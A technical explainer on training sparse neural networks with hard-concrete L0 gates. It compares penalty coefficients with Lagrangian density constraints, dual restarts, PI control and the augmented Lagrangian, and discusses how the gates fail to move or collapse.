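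The starting density can affect the finished network. Gallego-Posada and colleagues trained two ResNet-50 models on ImageNet with shared gates and a target density of 70%. Both reached the target, but the one that started at 98.95% had lower training and validation errors throughout and stayed closer to a ResNet-50 without gates. They attribute the difference to the other model's reduced capacity at the start. The size of the benefit is uncertain because they compared only two runs. They then used the better model's setting, $\rho = 0.05$, for all their ImageNet models and for their experiments with per-weight gates.

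In the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with one gate per weight, $\rho = 0.3$ would close the gates on a different random set of about 1.3 million weights at each early step. With $\rho = 0.05$, the number is about 176,000. The network can learn more easily with less of this noise.

A nearly open start puts the gates further from the point where they close. At $\rho = 0.05$ the location begins near 2.94 and must fall by 4.5 before the gate is closed half the time, compared with a fall of 2.4 from the other start. The penalty's slope, $\lambda p(1-p)$, is also about seven times smaller, and only 20% of draws give the location a slope from the data loss, down from 60%. The nearly open start is better for the free weights but slows the gates, so it may need a higher learning rate on the locations.

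### Two ways to fix a gate

If the gates stayed random after training, the same input could give a different answer each time, and no weight could be deleted for good. Louizos and colleagues fix each gate at

$$\hat z = \min\big(1, \max(0,\ \sigma(\log\alpha)(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma)\big).$$

Gallego-Posada and colleagues divide the location by the temperature first:

$$\hat z = \min\!\left(1, \max\!\left(0,\ \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log\alpha}{\beta}\right)(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma\right)\right).$$

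The second formula gives the gate's median. The gate $z$ never decreases as the draw $u$ increases, so the median draw, 0.5, gives the median gate. The logistic noise is zero at that draw, which reduces the sampling formula to the second formula. Gallego-Posada and colleagues point out that the first formula gives neither the median nor the mean, and that Louizos and colleagues offer no explicit reason for it. The two formulas agree at a temperature of 1.

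At the standard temperature they can differ by a whole network:

| Location | Probability open | Fixed gate, Louizos and colleagues | Fixed gate, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.40 | 0.043 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.65 | 0.223 | 0.119 |
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.777 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.957 | 1 |

Suppose every gate in a layer has a location of −2, which gives an expected density of about 40%. The first formula sets each gate to 0.043, so the fixed layer keeps every weight but scales it to about 4% of its ungated size. The median formula sets every gate to zero, which removes all the weights. During training the gates averaged about 0.14, so neither fixed layer resembles the one the rest of the network was trained with.

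The median is zero exactly when the gate is open at most half the time. The fixed gate is zero when

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log\alpha}{\beta}\right) \le \frac{-\gamma}{\zeta-\gamma}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \log\alpha \le \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}.$$

The open probability is $p = \sigma(\log\alpha - \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta})$, so it is at most one half exactly when $\log\alpha \le \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}$. This is the same condition, and it holds for every temperature and stretch. With the standard settings, the cut-off is $\log\alpha = -1.599$.

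The first formula has no such fixed point. It removes a gate when $\log\alpha \le \log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}$, which is −2.398 with the standard stretch. At a temperature of 2/3, a gate at this threshold is open 31% of the time. At a temperature of 0.1, it is open only 10% of the time, so the finished network would keep some weights that were absent from about 90% of training steps. The median formula is easier to defend because it keeps a weight only if it was present in more than half of training steps.

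The choice may matter little in practice. Gallego-Posada and colleagues saw no significant change in their preliminary experiments when they added the division by $\beta$. At the standard temperature, the two formulas lead to different removal decisions only for gates open between 31% and 50% of the time, and a well-trained network should have few of those.

Once the gates have fixed values, a program multiplies each free weight by its gate and stores the product. It can then discard the gates and their locations, so a fractional gate doesn't make the finished network larger.

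### When expected and realised density agree

If the median formula fixes the gates, the gap between the two densities is

$$\text{realised} - \text{expected} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{I}\big[p_j > \tfrac12\big] - p_j\Big).$$

Each gate contributes to the gap between expected and realised density by the distance from its open probability to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, so the gap is small when the locations have spread to the extremes. Suppose 300 of 1,000 gates have locations of about 2.3 and are open with probability 0.98, and the other 700 have locations of about −6.2 and are open with probability 0.01. The expected density is then 30.1% and the realised density is 30%.

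When gates stay bunched together, the fixed network can be denser or sparser than expected. Gallego-Posada and colleagues trained a LeNet-5 digit classifier with a weak penalty and shared gates. Its expected density was 92.80%, but the fixed network kept 100% of its weights. Gale and colleagues describe the same effect for single weights, where a weight that is zero in 10% of training steps is still present in the finished network. If bunched gates had open probabilities just under one half, the fixed network would instead remove all of their weights.

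The two densities can be equal before the gates have settled. If half the gates are open with probability 0.6 and half with probability 0.4, the expected density during training and the density of the fixed network are both 50%. But each training step used a largely random selection of weights, and the network almost certainly never trained with exactly the half that the median formula keeps. Huang and colleagues call this a train-test mismatch and remove the noise to avoid it.

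For a coin-flip gate, with the other gates and the weights held fixed, the penalised loss is linear in $\pi$, so its minimum is at 0 or 1 unless the weight's benefit exactly equals its penalty. Hard-concrete gates approximate coin flips, so most of them should drift towards 0 or 1. But we can't infer from this how fast they will move, and some runs end before the gates have separated.

Shared gates cause a second discrepancy, unrelated to randomness, because when a neuron's gate closes, the program can delete the weights that enter the neuron as well as those that leave it. Gallego-Posada and colleagues give the example of two successive layers with 80% and 70% of their gates open, where the second layer keeps only 56% of its weights. In their fully connected digit classifier, with a target of 35% in each layer, the expected density of the gates was 36% and the fixed network kept 10.6% of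 the weights. With one gate per weight, the share of open gates equals the share of surviving weights.

Gallego-Posada and colleagues also tracked the medians in the first layers of a fully connected network and a LeNet-5, both trained on MNIST with shared gates and a target density of 70% per layer. In the first epochs (passes through the training data), the medians clustered around 0.8. By the 50th epoch they had formed peaks at 0 and 1, and at the end of training about 30% were zero, as the target required. The fully connected network is the better evidence because its first layer has 784 gates, while the LeNet-5's has only 20.

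A gate whose median is 0 or 1 can still be quite random. The median reaches 1 at a location of 1.599, where 46% of draws are fractional, and a gate with a median of 0 may be open almost half the time. A more convincing sign of low randomness in the MNIST networks is that the share of zero medians matched the share of gates that were supposed to be closed.

Gallego-Posada and colleagues list the expected density of their per-weight networks but not the realised density. The realised density must be less than twice the expected density, because the median formula keeps only weights with an open probability above one half. Their ResNet-18, an image classifier trained with a target of 5%, had an expected density of 5.20%, so the fixed network kept less than 10.4% of the gated weights. Gallego-Posada and colleagues mention that a technique called proxy constraints could let training enforce the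 density of the fixed network itself.

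## Controlling density with a Lagrange multiplier

A user who wants a network at 10% density can't work out beforehand which penalty coefficient will produce it. Gallego-Posada and colleagues measured how density responds to the coefficient in a ResNet-18 trained on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, and in a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The gates were shared, one per output feature map, and a single coefficient covered each network. These were the expected densities at the end of training:

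| Penalty coefficient | ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 84.8% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| 0.001 | 85.1% | 91.2% | 90.5% |
| 0.01 | 83.8% | 88.9% | 88.7% |
| 0.1 | 73.6% | 48.1% | 71.9% |
| 1 | collapsed | 14.1% | 22.4% |

In the ResNet-18, raising the coefficient from 0.0001 to 0.01 changed the density by about one percentage point. Raising it to 0.1 lowered the density by ten points, and raising it to 1 closed every gate in a layer, so the network stopped working.

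The scale of the loss helps explain the flat part of the curve. The coefficient multiplies the density, which lies between 0 and 1, so at a coefficient of 0.01, closing every gate would reduce the penalty by only 0.01. By comparison, guessing at random among 200 classes gives a loss of about 5.3. A penalty that small can close only gates that contribute almost nothing.

The coefficient also doesn't carry over between tasks. With the same Wide ResNet and training settings, a coefficient of 0.1 left 48% of the gates open on CIFAR-10 and 72% on CIFAR-100.

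Searching for the right coefficient requires a full training run for each guess. Gallego-Posada and colleagues searched for one on their small digit classifier, again with shared gates, aiming for a density within one percentage point of 50%. They used bisection on a logarithmic scale, starting with one coefficient that was too low and one that was too high, then repeatedly halving the interval between them. This took at least six full training runs, even though they had chosen the two starting values to enclose the answer. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) repeated one of these searches in *Position* and needed seven.

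### Densities that no coefficient reaches

For some problems, no coefficient gives the density the user wants. Suppose training could produce only three networks, with densities of 20%, 50% and 80% and losses of 1.0, 0.85 and 0.5. A user with a budget of 50% should take the middle network, but its penalised loss is never the lowest of the three. At a coefficient of 0.833, the other two tie at 1.167 and the middle one has 1.267. At higher coefficients the 20% network has the lowest penalised loss, and at lower ones the 80% network does.

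No penalty coefficient gives the middle network the lowest penalised loss, because it lies above the straight line between the other two on a plot of loss against density. Ramirez and colleagues prove the same thing for a smooth problem, minimising $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below a limit. For every coefficient, the penalised function is lowest at one end of the range rather than at the point where $\sin x$ reaches the limit.

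It isn't known how often this happens with real networks. Ramirez and colleagues note that checking for such a gap would require knowing the trade-off curve near the target, which means solving the constrained problem first. The bisection searches did reach 50%, so for those networks the difficulty was the amount of computation needed to find the coefficient.

Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty is suitable when sparsity is a preference to weigh against accuracy. They object to using one when sparsity is a fixed requirement, for example because the model must fit in a certain amount of memory. The user then knows the required density and has no reason to care about the penalty coefficient.

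### The constrained problem

Gallego-Posada and colleagues therefore make the density a constraint. Write $d$ for the expected density, the average of the open probabilities $p_j$ over the $n$ gates, and $\tau$ for the target density. The problem becomes

$$\min_{\tilde\theta,\,\log\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde\theta\odot z)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}p_j \le \tau.$$

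Among networks that meet the target, the best under this formulation is the one with the lowest data loss, and extra sparsity makes no difference, whereas under a penalty each additional closed gate still improves the objective.

Gradient descent has no direct way to respect a constraint, so they use the Lagrangian, which adds the violation of the constraint to the loss with an adjustable weight:

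$$\mathfrak{L}(\tilde\theta,\log\alpha,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde\theta\odot z)\big] + \lambda\,(d-\tau), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

Training adjusts the free weights and locations to lower the Lagrangian, and adjusts the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ to raise it. To see why this enforces the constraint, suppose $\lambda$ could immediately take its best value. If the density $d$ were above the target $\tau$, $d-\tau$ would be positive and the Lagrangian could grow without limit as $\lambda$ increased, so minimising over the network rules out any network above the target. If the density were below the target, the best $\lambda$ would be 0, which leaves only the data loss.

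In practice both sides move in small steps. With step sizes $\eta$ and $\eta_\lambda$, the updates at step $t$ are

$$(\tilde\theta,\log\alpha)_{t+1} = (\tilde\theta,\log\alpha)_t - \eta\,\nabla\mathfrak{L}_t, \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_t + \eta_\lambda(d_t-\tau)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla\mathfrak{L}_t$ is with respect to the free weights and locations, and uses the current multiplier. This scheme is called gradient descent-ascent. The multiplier starts at 0, so at first training only lowers the data loss. While the density exceeds the target, the multiplier grows by the violation times its step size, which pushes the gates more strongly toward closing. When the density is below the target, the multiplier shrinks.

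The network update is the same as in penalised training, except that the current multiplier replaces the fixed coefficient. Ramirez and colleagues point out that setting $\eta_\lambda = 0$ recovers the penalty method. The method adds negligible computation because it calculates the density with the exact formula that the penalty already uses, and each constraint adds only one number to store. Many later papers update the multiplier first, then use its new value to update the network in the same step. This requires no more computation and has better convergence guarantees in some simple problems.

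### What the multiplier measures

If training settles at a solution with the density exactly at the target, the multiplier is the rate at which the best achievable loss would rise as the user lowers the target. With a multiplier of 0.5, lowering the target by one percentage point would raise the loss by about 0.005. Each open gate then adds $\lambda/n$ to the objective, so a weight is worth keeping if removing it would raise the loss by more than that. In a matrix with 16.8 million per-weight gates and a multiplier of 0.5, this threshold is about 0.00000003.

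Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, tested this interpretation in practice. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with shared gates and a target density of 30%, using a more elaborate update for the multiplier. They then retrained the network with the multiplier's final value as a fixed penalty coefficient, and the density ended very close to 30%. One constrained run therefore gave the coefficient that a bisection search would need several runs to find. But the final multiplier is informative only if it has settled at a nonzero value. On the same task, plain gradient ascent ended with a multiplier of 0, and reusing that value left every gate open.

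### How closely training meets the target

Under constraints, the networks in the first table reached these expected densities, with one target for the whole network and shared gates:

| Target density | ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80.5% | 80.0% | 80.1% |
| 65% | 65.5% | 65.0% | 65.1% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 50.0% | 50.2% |
| 35% | 35.7% | 35.1% | 35.5% |
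| 20% | 20.1% | 20.2% | 21.5% |

The density missed its target by at most 1.5 percentage points. The constraint made the density predictable, but it didn't make the networks more accurate. On CIFAR-10, the penalised network with 48% of its gates open and the constrained network with 50% open both averaged 4.02% error.

Gallego-Posada and colleagues also trained networks with one gate per weight, this time with a separate constraint for each layer. The expected densities were again close to the target, except at 1%:

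| Target density | Fully connected network, MNIST | LeNet-5, MNIST | ResNet-18, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.00% | 19.99% | 20.26% |
| 10% | 10.02% | 10.00% | 10.57% |
| 5% | 5.05% | 5.01% | 5.20% |
| 1% | 2.62% | 1.55% | 1.87% |

The ResNet-18 missed its 1% target by 0.87 percentage points, so it had almost twice as many open gates as the user asked for.

The results in the last column also took more tuning than the table shows. For the two MNIST networks, the multiplier's step size was 0.001 at every target. For the ResNet-18, it varied more than twentyfold, from 0.00009 at 20% to 0.0002 at 10%, 0.0007 at 5% and 0.002 at 1%. The constraint replaces the penalty coefficient with a step size, which may also need tuning when a large network has per-weight gates.

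Tuning the step size should still be easier than tuning a penalty coefficient, because the step size only affects how quickly and smoothly training reaches the same density, while the coefficient changes which density is best. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate this on a small classification problem that required an average predicted probability of at least 70% for one class. The constrained method met this target with step sizes spanning orders of magnitude, but no penalty coefficient on the same grid met it. That experiment had no gates, and nobody has published a comparable sweep for networks with one gate per weight.

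### Overshoot

The multiplier adds up all past violations, so it can remain large long after the density has reached the target. Suppose the target is 10%, the step size is 0.001, and the density stays at 99% for the first 1,000 steps. The violation is 0.89 at each step, so the multiplier grows to

$$1{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.89 = 0.89.$$

The gates then start to close, and the density falls to 8%. The violation is now −0.02, so the multiplier shrinks by only 0.00002 per step. If the density stayed at 8%, the multiplier would take 44,500 steps to return to 0. In the TinyImageNet experiments, which processed 100 images per step, that would be about 45 of the 120 epochs.

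Meanwhile, the multiplier would keep pushing gates shut, although the network already meets its target. The density would therefore probably fall further, which would make the multiplier shrink faster. But the density can't fall more than 10 points below a 10% target, so the multiplier can never shrink by more than 0.0001 per step, whereas it grew at almost nine times that rate.

The overshoot in real networks can be large. Sohrabi and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with shared gates and plain gradient ascent on the multiplier. The final density averaged 33% with a target of 50%, and 16% with a target of 30%. With a target of 10% it ended at 9.1%, so a lower target doesn't always lead to more overshoot.

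An overshoot satisfies the constraint, since the target is only an upper limit, but it wastes capacity. Any network allowed at 16% density is also allowed at 30%, so the best loss at 30% can't be worse than the best loss at 16%.

### Dual restarts

Gallego-Posada and colleagues deal with overshoot by resetting the multiplier to zero as soon as the density meets the target:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \begin{cases}\lambda_t + \eta_\lambda(d_t-\tau) & \text{if } d_t > \tau,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

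They call this a dual restart because optimisation theory calls the multiplier a dual variable. In the example above, the multiplier would drop from 0.89 to 0 in a single step once the density reached 10%, and training would go back to lowering the data loss.

They justify the rule with game theory. One player chooses the network to minimize the Lagrangian, and the other chooses the multiplier to maximize it. For a fixed network, the Lagrangian is linear in $\lambda$ with slope $d-\tau$. If the density is below the target, the slope is negative, so the second player's best choice is to set the multiplier to 0, whatever its previous value, as a dual restart does.

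This argument justifies the rule only when the density is below the target. When the density is above the target, the second player's best multiplier is infinite, which would wreck training, so the rule still increases the multiplier gradually. At exactly the target, every multiplier is equally good, and setting it to 0 is a convention.

After a restart, the multiplier is 0, so nothing holds the density down. Gates that reduce the data loss open again, the density rises slightly above the target, and the multiplier starts to grow. Gallego-Posada and colleagues observed these rises in a LeNet-5 with shared gates and found that the growing multiplier quickly corrected them. Their networks usually ended within about one point of the target, often just above it.

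Sohrabi and colleagues object that the restart rule relies on knowing exactly whether a constraint holds. A noisy estimate, a rounding error or a constraint that holds only for a moment can trigger a false restart. Noisy estimates aren't a problem for expected density, because training computes it exactly from the locations. But the density can still dip below the target for one step, and the restart then wipes out a multiplier that was close to its correct value. Restarts also make the multiplier at the end of training a poor guide to how much a lower density would increase the loss.

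### PI control

A second remedy takes into account how fast the density is changing. Sohrabi and colleagues borrow it from control engineering, where a proportional-integral (PI) controller adjusts, say, a heater according to both the current temperature error and the sum of past errors. Gradient ascent on the multiplier uses only the sum. Writing $e_t = d_t - \tau$ for the violation, their update in its simplest form is

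$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_t + \kappa_i e_t + \kappa_p(e_t - e_{t-1})\big).$$

The first term, with coefficient $\kappa_i$, is the ordinary ascent step. The second, with coefficient $\kappa_p$, is negative whenever the violation is shrinking, so the multiplier can start to fall before the density reaches the target.

For the 30% target, $\kappa_i = 0.0008$ and $\kappa_p = 14.4$. If the density is 40% and fell by 0.01 percentage points in the last step, the $\kappa_i$ term adds 0.00008 to the multiplier and the $\kappa_p$ term subtracts 0.00144. The multiplier therefore falls, whereas plain ascent would still raise it because the density is above the target.

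The formula in effect limits how fast the density falls. The two terms cancel when the violation shrinks by a fraction $\kappa_i/\kappa_p$ per step, here about 0.0056%. The multiplier drops if the density falls faster than this and rises if it falls more slowly. With about 390 steps per epoch, the limit is roughly 1.5 points per epoch at the start of training, when the violation is 70 points, and about 0.2 points per epoch once the violation is down to 10 points. The density therefore falls more slowly as it approaches the target.

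Sohrabi and colleagues compared the update rules on ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, with shared gates and one 30% target for the whole network. These are averages over five runs:

| Multiplier update | Final expected density | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 16.1% | 95.9% | 86.4% |
| Gradient ascent with negative momentum (−0.5) | 16.2% | 96.2% | 87.4% |
| Gradient ascent with dual restarts | 31.3% | 97.0% | 87.6% |
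| PI controller | 29.8% | 97.4% | 87.4% |

The PI controller came closest to the target and had the highest training accuracy. Its test accuracy was no better than that of dual restarts, given that both averages are uncertain by about 0.3 points. Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next and often speeds up ordinary training, didn't reduce the overshoot with either a positive or a negative coefficient.

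Dual restarts were more accurate at lower density. With a global target of 10%, they gave a test accuracy of 85.5%, compared with 83.4% for the PI controller. With a 10% target for every layer, the figures were 73.1% and 42.8%, although the PI result varied by about 15 points. On this evidence, there is little reason to prefer the PI controller for a very sparse network.

The controller also has an extra setting to tune, $\kappa_p$. At a 50% target, increasing $\kappa_p$ from 0 to 0.8, 4 and 9.6 raised the final density from 33.0% to 36.2%, 46.7% and 50.2%. The effect is monotonic, so bisection works, but each trial is again a full training run. The reported global results used a $\kappa_p$ of 9.6 for targets of 70% and 50%, 14.4 for 30% and 1.6 for 10%.

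All these comparisons used shared gates. Gallego-Posada and colleagues used dual restarts for all their per-weight networks, so it remains open whether a PI controller would do better when each weight has its own gate.

### Adding a quadratic term

The augmented Lagrangian is an older remedy, dating from 1969. It adds a penalty on the square of the violation. For a constraint that the density must equal the target, it is

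$$\mathfrak{L}_c = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde\theta\odot z)\big] + \lambda(d-\tau) + \frac{c}{2}(d-\tau)^2,$$

where $c$ is a positive coefficient. For an upper limit, the standard version switches the extra terms off once the density is far enough below the target.

The squared term makes it possible to reach solutions that a linear penalty can't. In the earlier example with three networks, take a multiplier of 0.833 and a target of 50%. Without the squared term, the 20% and 80% networks both score 0.75 and the 50% network scores 0.85, so the 50% network isn't chosen. The squared term adds $0.045c$ to the scores of the 20% and 80% networks and nothing to that of the 50% network, which becomes the best choice once $c$ exceeds about 2.2.

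Each network update uses only the multiplier's current value, so the multiplier in an ordinary Lagrangian has the same limitation at that moment as a fixed coefficient. It could oscillate around 0.833 while the network switches between the two outer densities without settling at the one between them. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) explain in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* that plain descent-ascent can fail to find such solutions for this reason.

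They also prove that the PI controller and the augmented Lagrangian are closely related. The augmented Lagrangian's slope with respect to any location is the data slope plus $\lambda + c(d-\tau)$ times the slope of the density. The network is therefore trained as if the multiplier were $\lambda + c(d-\tau)$, the accumulated violations plus a multiple of the current one. The PI controller uses the same sum as its multiplier, with $\kappa_p$ in place of $c$. The two methods produce identical sequences of networks for equality constraints. The sequences can differ for upper limits, such as a density target, but they converge to the same solutions.

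The equivalence holds only if the multiplier is updated after every gradient step on the network. The textbook augmented Lagrangian method instead minimises over the network, at least approximately, before each multiplier update. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the explicit quadratic term when the network takes several steps per multiplier update. They also warn that a large $c$ reduces oscillation but makes the problem harder for gradient descent, because the loss curves much more steeply in some directions than in others.

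*Structured Pruning of Large Language Models* (Wang, Wohlwend and Lei, 2019) prunes language models with shared gates. It adds $\lambda_1(d-\tau) + \lambda_2(d-\tau)^2$ to the loss and adjusts both coefficients by gradient ascent. The gradient with respect to $\lambda_2$ is $(d-\tau)^2$, which is never negative, so $\lambda_2$ can never decrease. The quadratic term pushes the density $d$ back up if it falls below the target $\tau$, but $\lambda_2$ must be large to cancel a large $\lambda_1$. With $\lambda_1 = 0.89$, a target of 10% and a density of 8%, $\lambda_2$ would have to exceed about 22 for the two terms together to push gates open.

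They also move the target gradually from a dense network to the final density, which limits the multiplier buildup that causes overshoot. If the density stays within two percentage points of the moving target, the multiplier reaches at most 0.02 after 1,000 steps at a step size of 0.001, compared with 0.89 in the earlier example. The gradual schedule also gives the data loss time to adjust as the gates close, and it would work with a PI controller or dual restarts too.

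### Projecting onto the budget

A projection method needs no multiplier. After each gradient step, it moves the gate parameters to the nearest point that satisfies the budget. For open probabilities, this means subtracting the same amount from each, setting any negative result to 0, and choosing the amount so that the average equals the target. For example, three gates with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 have a sum of 1.8. A target of 40% requires a sum of 1.2, so the projection subtracts 0.2 from each and leaves 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1.

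*Effective Sparsification of Neural Networks With Global Sparsity Constraint* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses projection with a different parametrisation of the gates. Projection can't overshoot as a multiplier can, because the amount it subtracts depends only on the current probabilities, not on past violations. Gallego-Posada and colleagues object that it works only for constraints with an efficient projection. A limit on the average probability has one, but a user who also wanted to constrain, say, the network's error on a certain group of images would need another method.

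To apply it to hard-concrete gates, the program would have to do the subtraction on the open probabilities and then convert them back to locations. A probability of exactly 0 corresponds to a location of minus infinity, so a gate there could never reopen. The budget would also have to shrink gradually, since projecting a newly initialised network straight to 10% would remove most of its capacity before it had learned anything.

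### One target or one per layer

A user can set one target for the whole network or a separate one for each layer. With separate targets, each layer $g$ has its own density $d_g$, target $\tau_g$ and multiplier $\lambda_g$, and the Lagrangian includes the sum of $\lambda_g(d_g-\tau_g)$ over all layers. Gallego-Posada and colleagues handled 48 such constraints at once in a ResNet-50, where tuning 48 penalty coefficients by hand would be impractical.

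A single target for the whole network usually gives better accuracy than separate targets for each layer, given the same number of open gates. With one multiplier, every gate has the same penalty for being open, so training can keep more gates open in the layers where they reduce the loss most. With separate targets, the multipliers generally differ between layers, so the loss would fall if a layer with a low multiplier had fewer open gates and one with a high multiplier had more.

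In the TinyImageNet experiments with shared gates and a 20% target, the network with a single constraint had an error of 42.9%, and the network with a constraint per layer had 47.1%. Both kept between 13% and 14% of the weights, but the first needed 31% of the original arithmetic operations and the second only 12%. This is because a weight in an early convolutional layer is used at many more positions in the image than one in a late layer. A constraint per layer may therefore be better for a user who cares mainly about speed.

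Giving each layer its own target also makes it harder to control every layer with the same settings. Sohrabi and colleagues set a 30% density target for each layer in their CIFAR-10 experiments. Gradient ascent left the layers with densities between about 5% and 13%. With dual restarts, densities ended between 30.0% and 30.9%, and test accuracy rose from 72.7% to 82.9%.

Gallego-Posada and colleagues tested per-weight gates only with separate targets, to match their magnitude pruning baseline. The argument for a single target also applies to per-weight gates, but they didn't measure how much it would help.

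### What the theory guarantees

Suitable versions of descent-ascent have been proved to converge on convex problems, where the loss has no separate valleys, but the loss of a neural network isn't convex. Gallego-Posada and colleagues point out that the game between the network and the multiplier may then have no stable solution, so the updates could oscillate forever. In their experiments the density settled quickly. They also tried the extragradient method, a more sophisticated update with stronger guarantees, and saw no significant difference.

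Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove a stronger result for the augmented Lagrangian, which also applies to PI control because the two are equivalent. Under certain regularity conditions and with a large enough $c$, the updates converge to any strict local solution of the constrained problem if they start close to it. The result doesn't guarantee that training will get close to a good solution from a random start. It also assumes that the updates use the full gradient of the loss, whereas network training estimates it from small batches.

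Ramirez and colleagues warn that a model can meet a requirement on its training data and violate it on new data. A density constraint avoids this problem because density depends only on the gates, not on the network's inputs.

### The constraint applies to expected density

The multiplier responds only to the expected density, so it can't correct a gap between the expected and realised densities. If every gate in a layer is open with probability 0.1, the layer meets a 10% target and the multiplier stops growing, even though fixing the gates at their medians would remove every weight.

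Gallego-Posada and colleagues suggest, but do not test, proxy constraints, an idea from Cotter and colleagues. The multiplier would instead grow or shrink according to the share of gates with a nonzero median. That share has no useful gradient, so the gates would still receive the gradient of the expected density. In the example layer the share is 0, so the multiplier would fall and the data loss could open gates again.

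With one gate per weight, a simpler way to correct the density after training is to sort the gates by location and keep exactly the share the user asked for, much as magnitude pruning sorts weights by size. This guarantees the number of weights kept, but if many locations lie close to the cut-off, the choice between them is nearly arbitrary and the network may need further training.

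## Gates that do not move and gates that all close

A penalty or a multiplier only pushes on the gates' locations. How the gates respond depends on the learning rate, the optimiser and the other terms in the loss. Training can fail in four ways:

| Failure | Expected density during training | Finished network |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled gates | Stays near its starting value | Dense |
| Sudden drop | Holds for a long time, then falls steeply | Sparse, but close to random guessing |
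| Gate collapse | Falls to about zero in one layer | Has a layer with no weights |
| Excess sparsity | Settles well below the target | Works, but with less capacity than the user allowed |

### The failed ResNets

Gale and colleagues ran into the first two failures with one gate per weight. They gated every convolutional and fully connected layer of a ResNet-50 and trained it on ImageNet, about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Without gates, the network reached 76.69% accuracy. In hundreds of runs, the gated network either kept its full accuracy and lost no weights, or became sparse and was about as accurate as random guessing.

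They tried initial dropout rates of 1%, 5%, 10% and 30% with 20 penalty coefficients, each with and without weight decay and label smoothing (a regulariser that softens the correct answers). They also doubled the training time, started with far more gates closed and changed the formula that fixes the gates. None of this helped. Training went fairly normally until the expected L0 began to fall, and then accuracy dropped severely.

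Gale and colleagues' Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, also with per-weight gates, reached 95.34% accuracy, compared with 95.45% without gates. Its gates were closed about as often during training as in the original experiments by Louizos and colleagues, but the fixed network had no zero weights. Runs that did produce zeros lost significant accuracy. Gale and colleagues acknowledge that settings they didn't try might have worked.

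### Why gates stall

Gallego-Posada and colleagues saw the same stalling in a Wide ResNet with shared gates, one per output feature map. At the original learning rate of 0.1, the gates' medians hardly changed during training. They then raised the learning rate for the locations alone to 6, and the medians spread out, with some reaching zero. These are their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over five runs that all started at an expected density of about 92%:

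| Setting | Gate learning rate | Expected density | Operations kept | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty coefficient 0.001 | 0.1 | 92.3% | 100% | 4.56% |
| Penalty coefficient 0.001 | 6 | 91.2% | 91.6% | 4.04% |
| Target 100% | 0.1 | 92.3% | 100% | 4.63% |
| Target 100% | 6 | 91.6% | 92.8% | 4.12% |
| Target 70% per layer | 6 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 4.10% |

The stalled networks were also less accurate, perhaps because their gates stayed random to the end.

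With a target of 100%, the multiplier stays at zero, so open gates add nothing to the loss. But at a learning rate of 6, the network with this target lost almost as many operations as the one with a penalty, so the data loss must have closed most of the gates that closed in both networks. The higher learning rate let the data loss move the gates, but a coefficient of 0.001 still had little effect.

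A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why. The network has 4,480 gates, so at an open probability of 0.92 the penalty's slope on an average gate is $0.001 \times 0.073 / 4{,}480$, or about 0.000000016. Momentum of 0.9 makes the steps about ten times larger. Over about 78,000 training steps, a learning rate of 0.1 would lower the location by about 0.001, but it has to fall by 2.4 for the gate to be closed half the time. Even a learning rate of 6 would lower it by less than 0.1.

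With one gate per weight, the constraint's push on each gate is usually much weaker. Density is an average over $n$ gates, so the slope on one location is $\lambda p(1-p)/n$. For a million gates that are each open 99% of the time, and a multiplier of 1, this is

$$\frac{1 \times 0.99 \times 0.01}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{-8}.$$

This explanation too is inferred from arithmetic; Gallego-Posada and colleagues do not give it. If the multiplier stayed at 1, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a learning rate of 0.1 and the same momentum would need about 100 million steps to lower such a gate's open probability to one half. Their TinyImageNet runs lasted 120,000 steps.

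Dropping the division by $n$ doesn't solve the problem, because the coefficient then has to be tiny. In a ResNet-50 with 25.5 million gates, a total penalty of 1 is only about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ per gate.

### Why density drops suddenly

Gallego-Posada and colleagues first trained per-weight gates in a ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet using SGD with momentum, as they had for shared gates. The network never became sparse when the gate learning rate was low. With a higher rate, the density didn't fall for much of training, then dropped suddenly to the target, and accuracy dropped with it.

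The slope of the open probability, $p(1-p)$, can explain the delay. It is 0.0099 when a gate is open 99% of the time and 0.25 when it is open half the time, so the push to close is about 25 times stronger at the second point. If all gates share one location and the multiplier is constant, the fall from 99% to 90% density takes about 3.6 times as long as the fall from 90% to 10%. A multiplier that grows during the delay makes the drop steeper.

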